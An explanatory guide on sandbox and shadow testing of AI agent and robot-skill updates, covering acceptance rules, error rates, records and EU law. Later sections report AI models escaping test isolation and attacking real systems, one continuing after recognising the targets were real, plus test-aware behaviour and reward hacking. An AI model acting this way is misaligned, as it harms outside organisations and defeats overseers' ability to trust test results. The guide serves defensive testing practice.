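Now suppose the rule sets a floor of five points below the active version in each condition. The candidate passes under normal conditions. During an outage, the whole paired interval lies below −5, so the candidate fails and the airline keeps the active version. If the tester had analysed the runs as separate samples, the interval would have included −5 and the result would have been inconclusive.

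A floor can also be a fixed success rate, but the active version may not clearly meet it either. If the floor is 65% during outages, the candidate fails because its 95% interval runs from 45% to 64%. The active version's result would be inconclusive because its interval runs from 60% to 78%.

### An average or a floor

The average rule gives users more completed tasks. With 10,000 runs a day, the candidate would fail 475 fewer times under normal conditions and 75 more times during outages, for a net gain of 400 completed tasks. The active version would have the better average only if outages affected more than 25% of use. A team that applies the floor gives up those 400 tasks every day until the developer repairs the candidate.

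But the calculation treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure during an outage is more than about 6.3 times as bad as an ordinary one, for instance because it leaves a traveller with two paid bookings, the candidate does more harm than good. The extra failures would also come all at once. During a bad hour, 15 more customers in every hundred would fail to rebook and turn to the same call centre. A floor doesn't depend on the 5%, which is an estimate from past records.

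The strongest argument for floors is a constructed example by Song. A developer changes the prompt of an agent that approves product reviews, so that it refers fewer angry reviews to a person. The total score rises from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes personal data in three of the 20 cases that test for it. The individual results in Song's table add up to 95.5%, so the average hides the problem even more than Song reports. Song's rule requires success in every repeated trial of every safety case, so this candidate fails.

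Song sets a stricter rule for changes proposed by an automatic process. The candidate must be at least as good as its predecessor in every family of tasks and better in one, and it must take no forbidden action. This rule would reject many sound candidates if applied to measured scores without a margin, because a candidate exactly as good as the old version will score slightly lower in nearly half of the families by chance.

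The two approaches work well together. Floors suit violations and any fault where a failure could injure someone or can't be undone, and the weighted average is a sensible way to choose among the candidates that meet the floors. In the airline's case, the developer could repair the outage handling and submit the result as a new candidate. That candidate would also need a new test under normal conditions, because the repair might reduce the five-point gain.

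### False acceptance and false rejection

A gate can make two kinds of mistake:

false acceptance rate = faulty candidates admitted / all faulty candidates

false rejection rate = sound candidates refused / all sound candidates

The detection rate is 1 minus the false acceptance rate. It means little on its own, because a gate that rejects every candidate has a detection rate of 1.

False rejections give users fewer improvements and also raise the share of admitted candidates that are faulty. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidates are faulty and the gate detects 75 of them. If it admits all 900 sound candidates, 25 of the 925 it admits are faulty, or 2.7%. If it rejects 55% of the sound ones, 25 of the 430 it admits are faulty, or 5.8%, even though the gate looks stricter.

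Stricter thresholds normally catch more faulty candidates but also reject more sound ones. In the threshold test by Qin and colleagues, detection rose from 37.5% to 75% and then to 100% as the thresholds tightened, with no false rejections. In the upgrade simulation, no setting led to an unsafe activation, and task success stayed between 67.5% and 69.7%. Since the looser thresholds missed most of the faulty candidates, the later stages must have prevented the unsafe activations. The simulation therefore doesn't show that loose thresholds would be safe without those stages.

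The 37.5% also doesn't follow from the published scores. With the appendix's thresholds lowered by 10%, only the candidates with interface faults would fail, which gives 25%. The different thresholds in the main text would give 50%.

The paper also tested the full gate under three deployment profiles:

| Profile | Faulty candidates detected | "False accept rate" | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
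| Simulation | 100% | 54.4% | 77.3% |
| Real robot with strict limits | 100% | 58.9% | 75.7% |
| Workspace shared with people | 100% | 64.4% | 75.4% |

The paper defines the false accept rate as the share of faulty candidates that the gate wrongly activates. That rate can't be 54% if the gate stopped every faulty candidate. The paper attributes the rise to stricter profiles rejecting more candidates, including some sound ones, so the column probably shows false rejections.

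The arithmetic supports this reading. The screening experiment had 18 sound and 24 faulty candidates per random seed, so the same pool over the five seeds used here would give 90 sound and 120 faulty candidates. The three percentages match 49, 53 and 58 out of 90, but no whole number out of 120 gives any of them. In another table, which compares versions of the pipeline, the rate is 100% for a system that admits everything, so the label has its stated meaning there.

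If the column shows false rejections, the gate rejected more than half of the sound candidates even in simulation, the most lenient profile. The zero false rejections in the screening experiment would then be very misleading about the whole gate. In a workspace shared with people, the gate rejected nine more sound candidates out of 90 than in simulation. Since it stopped every faulty candidate under all three profiles, the experiment can't show what the extra strictness gained.

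### The decision record

A test result is useful later only if somebody can find out what the team tested and why it decided as it did. The record should contain at least the following:

| Content | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| The acceptance rule and its date, with the reason for any later change | A reviewer who checks whether the team adjusted the rule to fit the results |
| Exact versions of the candidate, the active version, the model, prompts, tools, tasks and scoring software | An operator who has to restore the previous combination during a failure |
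| Each fault's type, strength, seed and target, and whether it took effect | The next tester, who has to repeat the test |
| Results for each condition with intervals, excluded runs, and earlier revisions that failed | The person who approves the candidate |
| The decision, the deployment profile, any restrictions and the approver's name | Operators, who need to know where the new version may run |
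| Faults and combinations that nobody tested | The people who monitor the new version or investigate an accident |

The audit record in Qin and colleagues' prototype covers the candidate's origin, its results at each stage, the activation decision and what happened afterwards. The published list of fields doesn't include the acceptance rule or the person who approved the candidate. Song adds a release manifest, a file that lists the exact versions of everything deployed together. If the new version fails, the operator restores the whole previous combination, because restoring only the old skill could leave it running with a prompt or tool that nobody tested it with.

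The approval lapses when any part of that combination changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after any change to the model, the prompt templates, the method of retrieving documents, or a major part of the document collection. The results then document why a company accepted an update or went back to the previous version.

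### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires robustness and record-keeping for high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment or credit scoring, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. An airline's rebooking agent would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. The Act doesn't prescribe noise levels, outage tests or numbers of runs. But Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand, so a provider who chooses the threshold after seeing the results doesn't comply.

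Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including those that help identify risks. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties apply to the system in use, so sandbox traces don't fulfil them. The sandbox results belong in the technical documentation, which must include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

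These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

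## What a sandbox pass does not show

A candidate that meets the acceptance rule has handled faults the tester chose, in an environment the tester built. Qin and colleagues compared what they found in their sandbox with what they found in shadow deployment, which gives a first idea of how much a pass can miss.

### Regressions that only shadow deployment found

Sandbox testing produced 60% of all detections in the experiment. Shadow deployment, in which the candidate doesn't act, added the other 40%. The table gives the average number of detections per random seed.

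| Regression | Found in the sandbox | Added by shadow deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-related drift | 24 | 17 |
| Stalls that end in a timeout | 18 | About 7 |
| Weaker recovery | 6 | 0 |
| Unstable retrying | 0 | 8 |

The text of the paper gives no number for the additional stalls, but the 60:40 split implies about seven.

The 40% doesn't mean that 40% of faulty candidates got through the sandbox. The screening experiment used 42 candidates per seed. If this experiment used the same pool, a single candidate often accounted for several of the roughly 80 detections.

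The split also leaves out regressions that both stages missed. A team can estimate those from the overlap between the stages, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next:

total ≈ n₁n₂/m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of regressions that each stage detects, and m is the number that both detect. Suppose the sandbox finds 48 regressions and shadow deployment finds 64, including 32 that the sandbox also found. The estimated total is 96. The two stages together found 80, so about 16 remain undetected. The real number would probably be higher, because the formula assumes that the stages miss regressions independently, and two simulated tests are likely to miss some of the same ones. Qin and colleagues report only what shadow deployment added, so readers can't make this estimate for their experiment.

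### What would have exposed the unstable retrying

The sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying, although retries are one of its five measures. Qin and colleagues attribute this to live timing, but their live inputs were also simulated. In the simpler of their two environments, a shadow evaluation took about four milliseconds per candidate, which is less time than an ordinary camera needs to capture one image. Whatever exposed the retries could therefore be programmed, and a sandbox could have included it.

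A robot arm's sandbox may not reproduce the timing of live camera images. Suppose the grasping skill checks the latest image 0.1 seconds after it closes the gripper. In a simulator that pauses while the skill computes, that image always shows the closed gripper. On a live system, the latest image may date from before the gripper closed. The skill then detects no box in the gripper, opens it and tries again. A sandbox can catch this failure if its clock keeps running while the candidate computes and the age of the images varies.

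For a software agent, the sandbox may lack other users. Suppose a booking service handles one request at a time, ten per second on average, and many copies of an agent together send it eight per second. With random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times,

P(reply takes longer than t seconds) = e^(−(10 − a)t)

where a is the number of requests arriving per second. The active version waits three seconds before it repeats a request, and only 0.25% of replies take that long. The candidate waits one second, and 13.5% of replies take longer. The repeated requests raise arrivals from 8 to about 9.1 per second, which makes 40% of replies late. Repeating those would raise arrivals to 11.2 per second, more than the service can handle, so the queue keeps growing.

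In a sandbox that runs one agent at a time, the request rate a is close to zero and only about one reply in 22,000 takes more than a second, so the candidate would look fine. To catch delays under heavier load, the tester has to run many copies at once or make the simulated service slow down as requests increase.

Shadow deployment can also produce false cases of unstable retrying. Suppose the candidate proposes opening the gripper while the active version keeps it closed. The next image still shows a closed gripper, so the candidate may propose opening it again and again. Qin and colleagues don't explain how they told such repeats apart from real unstable retrying.

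### The sandbox's contribution to the pipeline

Qin and colleagues also estimated how the pipeline would perform without some of its stages (an ablation). In the table, the unsafe activation rate is the share of activated candidates that behave unsafely.

| Pipeline | Faulty candidates detected | Faulty candidates activated | Unsafe activation | Task success | Rollback success | Policy violations |
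|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 67.7% | 79.6% | 8.0% |
| Without shadow deployment | 66.7% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 67.2% | 74.1% | 10.4% |
| Without online monitoring | 62.5% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 66.8% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Without the sandbox | 58.3% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 13.1% |
| Static checks only | 50.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 65.8% | 41.7% | 15.6% |

Without the sandbox, detection falls from 75% to 58.3%, and unsafe activation rises from zero to 12.5%. Task success falls by only 1.2 points, so an operator watching only that figure would hardly notice the difference. Static checks of the interface and policy still detect half of the faulty candidates, because half of the planted faults were interface or policy faults.

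The paper's text describes losing the sandbox as less severe than losing online monitoring, but its table shows the opposite on every one of the six measures except rollback success. Neither ranking is well supported. With 24 faulty candidates, the detection rates of 58.3% and 62.5% correspond to 14 and 15 candidates, a difference of one.

Qin and colleagues also calculated most of these figures without running the reduced pipelines. They switched off one or more stages in the decision logic and worked out the results from recorded traces of the complete pipeline. This method is particularly doubtful for the sandbox, because a candidate that the sandbox stopped would normally leave no traces from later stages, and the researchers would have had to assume how it behaved after activation. They write that reruns without shadow deployment and without monitoring came within two points of the calculated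 values, but elsewhere they say they have left such reruns for later. They mention no rerun without the sandbox.

The detection figures are also inconsistent. In every row of the table, a quarter of the faulty candidates are counted as neither detected nor activated. These may be the six marginal candidates that passed the compatibility checks. But if later stages caught them, as the paper reports, the complete pipeline should have detected 100%. The ablation makes it plausible that the sandbox catches faults the other stages miss, but the 17-point loss is too uncertain to show how many.

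### Faults that nobody planted

Both experiments relied on planted faults, and a sandbox that finds those may miss a fault that arises in real training. For example, a skill may learn to trigger the success sensor without grasping the box, a form of reward hacking. Qin and colleagues suggest a stronger test that uses faults of this kind, unknown to the people who design the checks. A team can approximate this by having one group plant the faults and another run the test without knowing what to look for.

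Simulation also leaves out worn motors, differences between robots, and people who walk into the workspace. Qin and colleagues propose a pilot on a real robot with one family of skills and two or three candidates. The pilot could reveal problems with timing, or with rollback while the arm is holding something, but it would test too few candidates to give a useful detection rate.

Some failures take longer to appear than a sandbox run lasts, and resetting the environment before every run removes any damage that builds up between runs. An agent's stored notes might fill with outdated facts over a week of use, but each sandbox run starts with empty notes. Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, reports that agents in use can degrade considerably while the usual external measures look normal. The evidence is thin, since the study followed six agent configurations for 15 days, identified only two episodes of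 degradation, and relied on a health score that Liu had developed. With little extra work, the tester can add a few long runs in which each version works through 100 tasks without a reset, then compare results on the last ten tasks with those on the first ten.

### Realism depends on the claim

It isn't very useful to ask whether a simulator is realistic in general. One with crude graphics and accurate contact forces could support a claim about how hard version 1.3 grips, but not a claim about how well it recognises boxes. Singh and colleagues therefore assess a sandbox's evidence relative to a stated claim. Six of their fifteen dimensions matter most for noise, delay and outages:

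| Dimension | Where it matters | How to check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and world fidelity | Noise | Compare the simulated sensor's errors with calibrated recordings from the real one | The images look convincing, but the errors are wrong |
| Timing fidelity | Delay | Compare the spread of delays and the number of missed deadlines under the expected load | A simulator with fixed time steps hides missed deadlines |
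| Network realism | Delay and outages | Compare traffic, lost messages and connections with the real network | The traffic is accurate, but nobody has linked it to the robot's movements |
| Actuator and plant realism | Late or inaccurate movement | Compare the simulated arm's response and contact forces with measurements | An ideal motor hides instability |
| Attack and fault injection | Outages | Record each fault's trigger, target and consequence, and compare them with real incidents | Convenient faults replace credible ones |
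| Sim-to-real transfer evidence | All of them | Run some of the same tests in both settings | The team treats success in simulation as proof |

"Plant" here means the physical equipment under control.

A sandbox needs to match the spread of real delays as well as their average. Suppose commands in the sandbox always take 0.1 seconds to arrive. On the real network, 95% take 0.05 seconds and 5% take 1.05 seconds, so the average is also 0.1 seconds. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 5 cm during the sandbox's delay, but more than 50 cm during a 1.05-second delay.

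Singh and colleagues grade each dimension as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The lowest grade among the dimensions that a claim needs sets the limit for the whole claim:

L(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D)

A claim about deployment is only as well supported as the weakest evidence for any dimension whose failure would invalidate it. Suppose a team claims that version 1.3 grasps safely while the warehouse network is congested. If its evidence is strong for sensing, moderate for the arm's movement and weak for timing, the claim has weak support. A better camera model or another 10,000 runs with the same unrealistic timing wouldn't strengthen it.

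The grades are judgements, and a team could get a better result by leaving an awkward dimension out of Rel(D). Singh and colleagues allow a team to omit a dimension only if the safety argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose a separate relay cuts the power when the grip exceeds 20 newtons. The claim that the gripper stays within that limit then depends mostly on the relay and much less on how well the candidate sees the box. But if the relay and the candidate read the same force sensor, one faulty sensor can make both fail.

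The researchers also graded how well existing types of sandbox support claims about deployment, using published descriptions rather than experiments. No type received a strong grade for sensing, the behaviour of physical equipment, or transfer to the real world. Better evidence could come from testing several versions of a system on matching real and simulated tasks, as the earlier SIMPLER project did for robot manipulation, and checking whether both settings rank the versions in the same order. Agreement would justify using the simulator to choose between versions, but not to estimate how hard a robot arm would hit a person.

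### Faults that are too regular

Injected faults are usually more regular than real ones. The tool is either up or down, the outage begins at a chosen call, and it ends after a fixed number of retries. A candidate can pass because its settings happen to fit this schedule. For example, if the fault always clears after two failed calls, an agent that tries three times will always recover.

Suppose that the lengths of real outages are exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 seconds, and that the agent makes all its attempts within ten seconds. The chance that the outage ends in time is 1 − e^(−10/60), or about 15%. The team would learn almost nothing about these outages from a 100% recovery rate in the sandbox.

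Real tools also fail partially. A search service may answer short queries but drop long ones. It may also recover for a few seconds and fail again, so an agent that has switched to a backup must decide whether to switch back. A test in which the tool is simply on or off never requires that decision.

The tester can make faults less regular but still repeatable by recording real outages and replaying them to each version with their original lengths and interruptions. Without recordings, the tester can draw random outage lengths once, save them and use them for each version.

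### When the isolation fails

The discussion so far assumes that the candidate stays inside the sandbox, but in 2026 several AI agents reached real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had given the models security exercises with fictional targets and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, which an outside company ran, had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

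Anthropic found the cases in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, so a tester with a few hundred runs would very probably have seen none. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic in a letter for not noticing the first case for about three months.

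These details come mainly from the company responsible for the tests. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had already published METR's review of its own incident, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

In two of Anthropic's three cases, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and looked for another. A tester who switches off a tool creates a similar situation. If an airline agent can't reach the reservation system, it may try whatever else it can reach, and the test is partly meant to measure that resourcefulness. Anthropic's models were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, so an airline agent is much less likely to break into a company. But it could still charge a real card or email a real customer if the sandbox contains working credentials.

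### Candidates that recognise a test

A capable model may notice that somebody is testing it and behave differently. Suppose a candidate recognises the sandbox in a share q of runs, breaks a rule at rate v₁ when it does, and at rate v₂ when it doesn't. The tester observes

violation rate = qv₁ + (1 − q)v₂

Suppose a candidate recognises the test in 80% of sandbox runs and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of the remaining runs. The measured rate of rule-breaking would be 1%, but the rate in live use, where there is no test to recognise, would be 5%.

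In Anthropic's incidents, the effect seems to have been reversed, because the models mistook real systems for part of a simulation. They also responded differently to signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, so they can't show how often recognising a test changes behaviour, or by how much.

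A model may also expect a grader where there is none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during training in February, Claude Mythos Preview addressed notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic undid three days of training to remove the habit. The notes don't prove that the model would have behaved differently without a reviewer, but a tester who finds similar notes in a candidate's traces has reason to check whether the candidate does.

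A tester can run the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User 1, and once with realistic records. If the violation rates differ, the sandbox's figures are a poor guide to live use. Similar rates are weaker evidence that the figures are a good guide, because the candidate may have relied on other signs present in both runs. A grasping skill has no way to detect a test, but it may depend on features of the simulator, such as boxes with perfectly clean edges, which the tester can also vary.

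Passing earlier tests is little reassurance here. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release checks. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Testers can do the same in an outage test by removing every permitted route and checking whether the agent reports failure or breaks a rule.

### Checks before and during a run

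Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its incidents and its advice to outside testers suggest these checks before a run:

1. Test the isolation from inside. Use the candidate's own account to try to reach an outside address, other machines on the network and the host computer's files. Repeat this before every evaluation, since one changed setting can open a connection.
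2. Keep real credentials out. Give the candidate accounts that work only in the sandbox, and store the key to the model provider's service outside it.
3. Choose names that nobody else uses. In one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional company shared its name with a real website.
4. Make sure the task has an acceptable ending. During an outage, this may be an honest report of failure, and the scoring has to accept it.
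5. Write limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open. A statement that there is no internet access becomes false, and a model that believes it may mistake real systems for simulated ones.
6. Look for a way out. Anthropic recommends asking the model itself to try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should stop and report if it succeeds.
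7. Set off the alarm. Make a harmless forbidden call and confirm that the monitor blocks it, ends the run and alerts a person.

A monitor should check each tool call against the stated limits before it goes out. If the monitor ends a run, the tester should count it as an attempted violation, not an infrastructure failure. The tester should also log network traffic separately, outside the sandbox, because the agent's transcript may not show where its requests went.

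How strong the isolation needs to be depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* separates the questions of which tools the model can use, whether it can break out to the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. A tester might let an agent run any code but block network access. For high-risk tests, the institute offers a separate virtual machine. The institute's testing software stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, which should also make it harder for a candidate to alter its own results.

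A robot needs a way to cut the power that doesn't depend on the candidate's software. Singh and colleagues point out that a software stop gives no independent protection if it waits in the same blocked queue as the other commands. They advise that, before the real arm moves, testers send outdated commands, delay some actions, record how the safety relay responds, and check that the arm doesn't resume an unsafe movement afterwards.

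### Why the sandbox is still necessary

Shadow deployment can't show whether a candidate recovers from a fault, because the candidate never acts. For each seed in Qin and colleagues' experiment, the sandbox found all six cases of weaker recovery, and shadow deployment added none. Recovery can be observed once the candidate is active in live use, but a failed recovery may then drop a real box or charge a real customer twice.

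A recovery rate based on live records also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. In a sandbox, the tester knows which fault occurred and what the right answer is.

Engineers can repeat a sandbox run by reusing its saved fault schedule, but they can't repeat a live run. If version 1.3 drops a box during a live network delay, nobody can rerun that moment with version 1.2 to see whether it would have held on.

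The tester also doesn't have to wait for rare faults. If the reservation tool goes down once a month, observing 40 live outages would take more than three years. A sandbox can produce them in an afternoon without affecting customers.

When shadow deployment or online monitoring reveals a regression that the sandbox missed, the tester can save the inputs and their timing as a new sandbox test. For example, if unstable retrying first appeared under live timing, the tester can then check the next candidate for it before giving that candidate any live inputs.
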